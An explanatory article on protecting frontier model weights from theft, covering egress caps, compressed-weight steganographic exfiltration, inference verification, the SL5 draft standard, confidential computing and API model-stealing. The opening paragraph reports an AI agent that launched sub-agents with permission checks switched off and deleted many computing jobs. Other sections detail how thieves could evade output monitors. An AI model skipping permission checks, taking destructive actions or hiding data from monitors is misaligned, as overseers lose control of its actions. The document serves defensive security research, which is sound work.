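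One incident in the August report shows how difficult the monitoring is. An employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, although its monitoring of AI use still doesn't cover every employee on sensitive machines. Nobody has suggested that the weights were at risk, but an insider who wanted to steal them would look for this kind of gap in monitoring.

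Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. As the company adds computing power, it has to protect weights in more places, run by providers whose security varies. AI also gives attackers new abilities faster than defenders can improve. And as a company gets better at stopping misuse and distillation through its public service, attackers have more reason to steal the weights instead.

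Only a little of this is public. The appendix on weight security in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, took up about two pages out of more than 100. Even so, the August list gives outsiders more information than a general assurance would.

### Spies, staff and buildings

OpenAI's statements to the press are less specific. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the company told the Financial Times it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously and "as a matter of national importance". In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. Its offices have turnstiles, tented areas, and private meeting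 rooms separate from those visitors can use.

Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies, for jobs that involve watching its own staff for signs of trouble. It told the Financial Times that it vets employees strictly and monitors insider risk. In its stock market filing, the company warned that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states or competitors could pressure employees after they are hired. RAND's list includes both methods, as "candidate placement" and "extortion".

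People with this background could help a company meet RAND's higher levels. SL3 requires a security team with experience of advanced, persistent attackers, and SL4 requires people who have dealt with intelligence agencies. But we can learn very little from a company's hires and turnstiles about who can copy the weights, or whether an outside team has tried to steal them.

The reported December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend security levels for models that reach certain dangerous abilities. It also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

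### Whether a company should pay for SL4 or SL5 alone

That condition reflects a dispute over who should move first. Brianna Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. According to Mehta, these measures could slow development of new models. A company that accepted the delay while its competitors did not could lose customers, researchers and eventually the money to pay for security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, and argues that companies' incentives don't match the public interest.

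Anthropic deals with the problem by keeping two sets of standards. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one covers what the company will do on its own and the other what it would like the law or some other authority to require of everyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it intends to manage its models' risks, begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The recommendations name RAND's SL4 and include protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. So Anthropic recommends a higher level of security for everyone than it has reached itself. Mowshowitz accepts that the two standards can differ, but has reservations about how Anthropic uses the distinction here.

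Companies also have a security argument for waiting. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one model gets stolen is 36%. If one company spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 2%, the combined chance falls to about 22%. That figure assumes the thief does not react. A state that needs only one of the models can give up on the well-protected company and put all its effort into the other. Most of the public benefit then disappears, and the careful company alone has paid for the extra security.

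The argument fails if the models are not equally good. A state would prefer the best model, so the company that has it cannot count on thieves stealing a weaker one instead. That company also gets much of the benefit of its own security, which protects its investment in training and the service it offers the public. Even a selfish company therefore has reasons to spend more on security than its rivals, though probably less than the public would want, because it would not bear all the harm from a stolen model.

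The other reason not to wait is that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months, as War on the Rocks (2025) argues. If every company waited for its competitors or for a law, none could offer SL4 protection when it became necessary. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before investing heavily in the next, but it advises those that must climb several levels within a few years to start on the slowest measures early.

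A rich company can reasonably start developing secure hardware or planning an isolated data centre even if its rivals do not, because this work costs money but need not get in the way of current research. Cutting the number of people with access to the weights from hundreds to a few dozen, however, would affect research every working day. The fear of falling behind is most reasonable for measures like this, and a rule for all developers would help most with them.

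Neuberger favours such a requirement. Rosen wants the government to give companies specialised expertise and classified information about threats. These proposals complement each other, since a company can hardly design defences against secret methods it doesn't know about. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also favours a partnership between government and industry, but warns that government involvement has its own risks. A national rule would spread the burden among domestic competitors but would not slow down foreign ones, so companies could still object that it puts them at a disadvantage abroad.

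## Limits on outgoing data and an experiment on compressing stolen weights

Most of the controls RAND recommends are meant to keep attackers away from the weights. An egress limit, the cap on outgoing data that Anthropic already uses, still works after an attacker has reached the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such caps in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. A model's weights are very large, while its answers are mostly short pieces of text. If the servers that hold the weights connect to the outside world only through a cable that carries at most 100 GB a day, an intruder who controls all of them would still need 36 days to send out a 3.6 TB model. The cap works even if the defender doesn't know how the intruder got in.

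However, the cap has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for. Greenblatt thought that over a model's lifetime these might add up to less data than the model itself. He imagined a future 100 TB model that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) for every person on Earth. If the company could compress the text to a tenth of a bit per token, all 8 billion books would take up 10 TB. That rate was optimistic, since compression in a small experiment reported in the same post got below one bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach a tenth without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model.

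Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that a cap on outgoing data could cheaply force thieves to break through physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. He is not a security expert and called these numbers guesses.

Later figures give a smaller safety margin. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post by one of the researchers who later tested Greenblatt's idea, gives rough estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. If outgoing data were capped at just enough to serve customers, a thief who took over the whole connection could copy the model in about a day.

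### How long a hidden theft would take

A thief who filled the whole connection would leave customers without answers, and somebody would notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider a more patient thief, who controls the server but cannot enter the building. The company inspects all outgoing data, so the thief hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and collects them through fake customer accounts. The time this takes is

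days = (model size × compression fraction) ÷ (data per user per day × accounts × hidden share)

The compression fraction is the compressed size divided by the original size, and the hidden share is the part of the output that can carry stolen data.

Brown and colleagues assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, which is 240,000 bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the text for hidden data. That comes to 4.8 × 10⁹ bits (600 MB) a day, so stealing the weights takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the thief first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes about 188 days.

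If the company has the same chance p of noticing the thief each day, a theft that takes d days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^d. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1%, which gives the thief about a 0.25% chance of stealing the full model and about an 83% chance of stealing the compressed one. The result depends as heavily on detection as on compression. If p were 1%, even the compressed theft would succeed only about 15% of the time.

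Images, speech and video make the theft much faster because they take up far more data than text.

| What an average user receives each day | Full model | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

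A company can avoid most of this by producing images, speech and video on separate machines, as Brown and colleagues suggest. The servers running the language model then need to send out only text.

The 6,000-day estimate and the blog post's one-day estimate start from similar traffic. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive 240,000 bits a day. That adds up to 3 TB a day, enough to carry the 3.6 TB model in 1.2 days. The estimate rises to 6,000 days because the thief can use only 0.2% of the accounts and a tenth of the text. A cap set at the level of normal traffic guarantees a delay of only 1.2 days. The rest of the delay depends on the company noticing a thief who uses more accounts or hides more data in each answer.

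### How far a thief could compress the weights

Companies also compress their models, but they usually stop at around a quarter of the original size because the compressed copy must run quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights further, accepting a file that is useless until someone spends weeks repairing it.

Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. For example, if a group has eight weights and the list has 256 patterns, identifying the group's pattern takes only 8 bits, or one bit per weight, plus a little space for the list. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, they trained the model further to repair the damage.

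They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before compression it scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. At 1.15 bits per parameter, a fourteenth of the original size, it scored 54.9%, and at 0.58 bits it scored 48.4%. When compressed to either size with AQLM, a leading method for compressing models for ordinary use, the model did no better than guessing. The researchers also gave a model with random weights the same further training, and it scored 25.6%, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

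Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits per parameter and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. The last score is below that of the uncompressed smaller model, which anyone can download for free. Part of the fall may be because the researchers repaired Qwen2-7B with only 50 million tokens of training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model. A real thief could use more, since even 1 billion tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train Qwen2.

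The 1/32 in the worked example means half a bit per parameter, slightly below the lowest setting for which Brown and colleagues report test scores. The model in the example is also more than 250 times as large as Qwen2-7B. Brown and colleagues expect large models to compress better, mainly because the weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to their original values even at 0.1 bits per parameter. But they did not have the resources to run full tests on that model, and a model whose weights are close to the originals on average can still produce bad answers.

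Other evidence on large models is mixed. *BitShare* (2026) presents a method for storing weights compactly and measures the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Among Llama 2 models, the larger ones tolerated more compression. Perplexity doubled at 2.02 bits per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model and at 1.61 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Among Llama 3 models, the 70-billion-parameter model's perplexity doubled sooner, at 2.91 bits compared with 2.30 for the 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger model then got worse more slowly. Llama-3-70B was also much easier to damage than Llama-2-70B. A common explanation is that Llama 3 was trained on far more text and so makes fuller use of each weight. If so, today's leading models may be harder to compress than the ones in these experiments.

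It may also be hard to compress weights below one bit each. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) found in *Sign Lock-In* that the signs of trained weights (positive or negative) look like coin flips, which can't be stored in less than one bit each without errors. A thief who goes below one bit per weight therefore has to lose some of the signs and rely on further training to compensate. Qwen2-1.5B's 48.4% at 0.58 bits shows that this can partly work.

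The 1/32 figure is therefore an extrapolation. If a leading model behaved like Qwen2-7B, a thief willing to lose five points on MMLU could compress it to about 3 bits per parameter. The text-only theft would then take about 1,130 days and succeed about 32% of the time. That is still far higher than 0.25%, so the main point holds even under a much weaker assumption about compression.

The models in the experiment are also old. Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* had already reported compression of up to 16 times in 2024. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so a damaged model might still answer multiple-choice questions but fail at a long programming job, where small mistakes add up.

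Brown and colleagues list several limitations of their analysis. They assumed the chance of detection stays the same however active the thief is, although running 200,000 fake accounts should attract more attention than running 200. They used single estimates or ranges for the inputs instead of probability distributions. They ignored the computing needed to compress the weights on the hacked server, which the company might notice, though a thief could make this less obvious by compressing the weights in small pieces. They also left hardware security out of the scenario.

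### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. The first makes the weights harder to compress. Compression works by finding patterns, so the researchers trained a small model further with a penalty for similarities between the rows of numbers in its weights. This made compression only 3 to 10% harder. If the compressed file were 10% larger, the 188 days would become 206.

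The second defence regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. This is possible because some parts of a model affect the answers only through their product. The company can double one number and halve the other without changing the product, and it would do the equivalent with whole tables of numbers. But a thief can work from the unchanged product, and Brown and colleagues showed that this could recover a working layer with very little training. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

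They thought the third defence, a forensic watermark, was the most promising. The company makes tiny changes to selected weights in a copy of the model. Only the company knows the pattern of changes, which records when and where it made the copy. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second. The researchers could still read it without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens.

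They did not test the mark against someone deliberately trying to remove it. The fine-tuning was also very light compared with the 50 million to 1 billion tokens they used to repair compressed models, and heavy compression would probably disturb the marked weights more than fine-tuning does. The company needs to see the stolen weights to read the mark, which might be possible if somebody published them, but not if an intelligence service kept them on its own machines.

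### Compressing the answers

Defenders can use compression too, because text compresses very well. A company could put the same small model, one it would not mind losing, on both sides of the capped connection. The small model predicts each token of the answer, and the servers send only enough data to correct its predictions, so the customer receives exactly the same text. A token to which the small model gave a 50% probability takes one bit to send, and one to which it gave 99% takes about 0.014 bits.

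Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). A general-purpose small model compressed the conversations to 18% of their size, and versions trained on particular topics reached 9%. In the blog post's example, this would let the company lower its cap enough that stealing the model would take about ten days instead of one. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible reduced solutions to competition maths problems to below 4% of their original size, but customers would then get a different text.

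The ten bits in the title refer to a more extreme method. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its own work. The much stronger Opus answers them, and Haiku tries again. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to cross the connection, because a copy of Haiku on the other side can produce the same questions. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had failed, Haiku then solved 23 to 72% on the easier tests and 7 to 38% on the harder ones.

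Much of this improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On school maths problems it recovered 23.3% with Opus's answers and 19.1% when it answered its own questions, and on competition maths it did better without Opus. The researchers also gave Opus the correct solution, which a real service would not have. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that the method could extend the one day to 250 days if it worked reliably, but says it is not ready for use. The tenfold gain from ordinary compression is much better supported.

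Ordinary compression would not slow the patient thief that Brown and colleagues describe, though, because it preserves the text exactly, including any data the thief has hidden in it. To stop the thief, the company has to leave less room in the text for hidden data.

### Checking answers by recomputing them

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recomputing some of the answers on a separate, trusted server. A server chooses each token from the model's probabilities using random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. A second server with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same token. If the hacked server changed a token to hide data in the output, the two tokens will differ.

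They also differ occasionally even without a theft, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which the chips add the numbers. In the experiments, this left more than one possible token in about 2% of positions. The thief can hide one bit where the checker would accept two tokens, and nothing where it would accept only one. Checking takes less computation than writing the answer, because the model can process a finished text in one pass and the company only needs to check a random sample.

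On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, while flagging fewer than 1% of legitimate tokens. A theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that checking limits a thief to about 0.1 bits per token. If three words take about four tokens, the 200,000 fake accounts in the earlier example would need more than 18 years to collect the model, even compressed to 1/32 of its size. But a thief who controlled every answer from a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak a 1 TB model in under three days. Checking therefore helps most when the thief can use only a small part of the traffic.

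The method also requires the company to keep the checking server and its records secure from the intruder, and to choose which answers to check in a way the intruder cannot predict. It assumes that the intruder has no other way to send signals, such as by varying the time between messages. It only detects the theft, so someone still has to respond.

Rinberg and colleagues let security teams decide how many suspicious tokens should set off an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026) tested a simple rule that sounds the alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. Across 250 answers, the rule raised false alarms for nearly all honest servers. It also missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed.

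Their own method adds up evidence over many answers. It keeps a score that rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding would rarely cause and falls otherwise. They set the alarm to have at most a 1% chance of ever going off on an honest server, as long as the customers' requests and the software stay similar to those used to calibrate it. The method caught every thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

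A thief who knows the seed can limit changes to tokens that rounding could plausibly have altered. On two of the four models, the new method almost never caught this thief within 250 answers, even at the highest rates tested, between 0.03 and 0.05 bits per token. A leak this slow is a poor way to steal a whole model, but it is enough for small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 128-bit encryption key would fit into about 4,300 tokens, or six and a half pages of text, and that key might be all a thief needs if they already have an encrypted copy of the weights.

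### What a cap cannot stop

An egress limit only covers the connections where the company enforces it. It doesn't protect a backup on another network or stop an employee from walking out with a disk. Compressed to 1/32 of its size, the 3.6 TB model would fit on a memory card smaller than a fingernail.

Greenblatt therefore suggested a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance. Once the weights were inside, only people could leave, and guards would search and scan them on the way out. Staff would work in groups of five who watched one another. Even then, somebody might smuggle out a storage device that a metal detector would miss, or hide a small robot during construction that could later drill out of the building with the data. Greenblatt still thought that forcing thieves to use such methods would be a big win.

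An intruder may not need to take the weights. Someone who controls the servers can run the model there without the company's filters and send out only the answers, which are as small as those sent to customers. A cap on outgoing data also can't prevent distillation, because it has to let paying customers' answers through.

Limits on outgoing data also do little to protect smaller files. Some companies adapt a public model by adding a small file of extra weights, often about 100 MB. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calculates that a thief could take that file in 2.4 hours if the company's normal traffic is 1 GB a day. No practical cap could stop the theft of a research method that fits in a few pages.

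## A draft standard for protecting weights from states

A cap on outgoing data is one part of a larger design for protecting weights from the most capable states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that had started a year earlier. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centres contributed to the technical work. The contributors included OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they do not necessarily endorse the standard.

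The draft standard is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure. A billion dollars is about a tenth of Anthropic's recent quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure, so a state might well think a leading model is worth that much.

The task force wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The standard is meant mainly for companies close to automating AI research, whose best models may be worth more as researchers than as products. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*,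 AI companies on their present course will probably automate their research before they reach SL5. The institute hosts the task force, so it has an interest in stressing the urgency.

### From the weights outward

The innermost part of the design is the weight enclave, a group of machines in a single building that hold the protected weights. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training, running the model and studying its internal workings. The machines run only programs that the company has tested and marked with a digital signature that a machine can check. Programmers cannot open a session and try out a few lines of code. An intruder would therefore have trouble running a program to copy the weights.

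Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure, because the right cap depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take. To stay under the cap, they suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or combining results inside and sending out only a summary. The protected model can also write a general plan for an experiment and leave the details to weaker models outside.

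Those weaker models run on a wider company network, where the rules about code are looser so that research can move quickly. This network has no connection to the internet or any other outside system, so an engineer in Linwei Ding's position could not have uploaded files from it to a personal cloud account. The network can link several sites, but traffic between them has to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly, and anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks.

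New data still has to come in, and it could carry an attack, such as training examples planted to corrupt the model. The data waits in a separate staging area while software screens it and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that today's detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

A network with no outside connections cannot serve the public. RAND made an exception at SL5 for copies in service, but the draft covers only development, training and use inside the company. If the company also sold access to the model, it would need copies outside this network, which a thief could try to steal. So the design is much better suited to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

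The rooms follow US government rules for places where officials handle intelligence secrets. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Shielding around the rooms blocks the equipment's faint signals. The racks in the enclave have their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. This stops spies from listening, and is also a precaution in case an advanced model varies its hardware's emissions to send hidden messages.

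Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form based on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

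Only people at the highest level may enter the shielded rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Two people must also approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian from that level. Under these rules, a spy would have to recruit or deceive two people instead of one.

### How a chip can hide the weights from its own server

An AI chip sits in a server whose main processor and operating system, together called the host, normally have access to the chip's memory. An intruder who takes over the host can then read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. In the form that SL5 requires, it works as follows:

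1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the basic software that controls it. It rejects any other firmware and records what it loaded.
3. The chip signs this record with its key and sends it to the computer that has the weights. This proof is called attestation. The computer can now tell that it is dealing with a genuine chip running approved firmware, without having to trust the host.
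4. The computer sends the weights in encrypted form. The chip blocks the host from the part of its memory that will hold them, and only then decrypts them.
5. The chip does the computation and encrypts the results before it lets the host read that memory again. Chips that work together check one another's identity and encrypt the data they exchange.

The chip also has to check the signature on every program it runs. This may not be enough, because an intruder could combine approved operations in a harmful way. For example, one operation might copy numbers to another part of memory, and a second might send out whatever is stored there. Each is harmless alone, but together they could leak the weights. The chip could enforce an approved order of operations, or the company could merge small operations into larger ones and check those. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether either method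 is practical for training or for studying a model's internal workings.

Current chips do only part of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check code, whereas SL5 requires the AI chip to do both itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their protection is meant to stop. The weights are unencrypted in the chip's main memory because, as Jain and colleagues explain, decrypting them at every access would slow the chip too much. Researchers have reconstructed models from unencrypted traffic between a server and its AI chips, and have copied the contents of chip memory. Jain and colleagues warn that physical probing could expose the weights even with confidential computing switched on.

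Confidential computing also slows responses by roughly 10 to 20%, and a single unprotected machine in a group can expose the weights. The largest protected group Jain and colleagues identify is one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. A company that needs better chips has to ask for them years ahead, while the manufacturer is still designing them.

### A cheaper defence in software

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues proposed in June 2026, consists of about 300 lines of code and needs no new chips. It makes stolen memory harder to interpret by loading the model's layers in random order and scattering them across the chip's memory in 2 MB pieces. It also fills the link between the chip and the server with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over it.

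Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM with a memory-copying attack from earlier research. Without CloakLM, they could reassemble 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours, but with it they could not reassemble even a 64 MB model in that time. Their attack tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer, and 32 pieces can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. In another test, they simulated spying on the link to copy a small image classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

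CloakLM added only about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte and had no measurable effect on the speed of answers. However, a better attack might not need to try every order, because the numbers in neighbouring pieces may resemble each other enough to show which belong together. Jain and colleagues did not test this. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, a delay that would do little to deter a patient thief.

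CloakLM also assumes that the host is secure, since anyone who controls the host can look up where each piece went. It therefore can't replace the SL5 design, which has to work even if a state has taken over the server. It could still help protect copies in rented data centres.

### Hardware that only runs a model

*AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth in importance. Gekker and colleagues think companies can start using it now. They call for a common way to check attestations from different manufacturers' chips, better measurements of how much it slows computation, and protection for models during training as well as in service.

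The tamper-resistant hardware on the same list would take longer to develop. Called a secure weight module, it would hold the weights and run the model inside one sealed device. The company would load the weights into a part of its memory that can be written only once, with fixed circuits to stop them from leaking into the part that handles questions and answers. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, so an intruder would have far less to attack. It might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that its main protections work. If someone tried to open it, it could erase its secrets.

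Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing tamper resistance able to withstand a state would take 18 months to four years, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production. They suggest keeping the loss of speed below 10%. Like a cap on outgoing data, the module would not stop distillation. They propose limiting how much each answer reveals, but have no general solution.

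### What it would cost

The most obvious drawback is slower research. Someone studying a model's internal workings may want to change a line of code, look at the result and try again within minutes. In an enclave, each new program would need testing and a signature before it could run. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the delay, but trials could help do so. According to MATS, Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies.

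Training one model across several sites would be harder still. The sites normally exchange updates over a fast network, and for a large model these updates could easily exceed the cap, in which case couriers would have to carry them on disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with one exchange a day, but they call this speculative and accept that the rule may make such training infeasible. One of their main open questions is whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state. If they could, the rule might be unnecessary.

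The schedule may also be too optimistic. Gekker and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years, until 2031 or later, and need active government support. Nevo had already proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

Companies may need the government's help most in vetting job candidates. In California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. A company would not want a suspected spy to read that report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, testified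 to the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence.

Strict vetting could also drive away people the companies need. In July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of excluding them by nationality. It also recommends reserving the deepest checks for the few who could move the weights. The draft has no settled method for screening people who are not US citizens.

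In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The agencies could help by vetting staff, sharing threat intelligence and testing defences with the companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. If the government did the vetting, the agencies could keep sensitive findings to themselves and give the company only a recommendation.

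### Whether any company could resist a determined state

Some sceptics doubt that any company could keep a file it uses every day safe for even two years if a leading state made stealing it a top priority. Some experts RAND consulted were similarly pessimistic. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 could plausibly defeat such an operation. Even that would be hard to test because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, no commercial red team can fully imitate a leading state. They suggest giving testers a head start, such as an insider's password or access to the building.

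The sceptics also expect companies to find complete isolation too burdensome, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The draft makes this possible by letting a company choose its own data cap, decide which of the government's building rules apply, and have its own security chief certify the result. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside inspector would make it harder for a company to claim SL5 after leaving out the most inconvenient requirements.

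## Copying a model through its public interface

None of the defences in the SL5 draft would stop a paying customer from studying a model's answers. A customer with only black-box access can sometimes recover a few of the weights from those answers, but a rival would gain much more by training another model to give similar answers.

### What the outputs reveal about the weights

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that customers could copy simple models sold as online services. Suppose a bank's model multiplies 20 numbers describing a loan applicant by secret weights, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability that the applicant will repay. The formula for the last step is public, so a customer can convert the probability back into the total. Each query then gives one equation with 21 unknowns (the 20 weights and the constant), and 21 well-chosen queries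 are enough to solve for all of them.

Later researchers copied small neural networks almost exactly by changing the input numbers slightly and measuring how the output changed. This method doesn't work on a language model because its inputs are whole words or word fragments. Language models are also far larger, and their services return rounded numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) avoided these problems by starting from the last layer instead of the first.

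Before a language model chooses its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width. The last layer multiplies and adds these numbers to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width: the largest of Meta's first Llama models has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

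Imagine a model with five words and a width of two, so that it condenses every prompt into two numbers, a and b.

| Word | How the last layer computes its score | Prompt 1 (a = 1, b = 2) | Prompt 2 (a = 3, b = 1) | Prompt 3 (a = 2, b = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | a | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | b | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | a + b | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | 2a − b | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| cow | a − b | −1 | 2 | 3 |

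An outsider sees only the scores. The scores for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1, and the scores for any fourth prompt would also be a weighted sum of the first two columns, because all five scores depend on only two numbers. The outsider can therefore find the width by collecting columns until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Here that happens after two columns, so the width is two.

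The first two columns also reveal most of the last layer. In both, the score for "fish" is the score for "cat" plus the score for "dog", just as in the secret formulas, and the same goes for "bird" and "cow". The outsider can't tell what a and b were, because a model with hidden numbers twice as large and multipliers half as large in its formulas would give the same scores. More generally, the outsider recovers the layer up to a linear change, meaning that the copy's hidden numbers are some unknown mix of the original's.

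Real scores are imprecise, so later columns never fit perfectly. Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the mismatch suddenly became tiny. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they found it at 2,047.

The researchers knew of no commercial service that revealed all its scores. However, OpenAI's service showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature developers use to encourage or prevent particular words. The researchers combined these two features to recover the full list of scores a few at a time.

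With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models. For an old model called ada, finding the width (1,024) cost about $1, and copying the whole last layer cost about $4. For babbage, which has a width of 2,048, the costs were $2 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. Copying the last layers of these two models would have cost an estimated $2,000 and $8,000, and the researchers chose not to try.

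OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested refusing requests that both adjust the scores and ask for probabilities, because the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination. A company can also add meaningless numbers to the hidden list to make the model look wider than it is.

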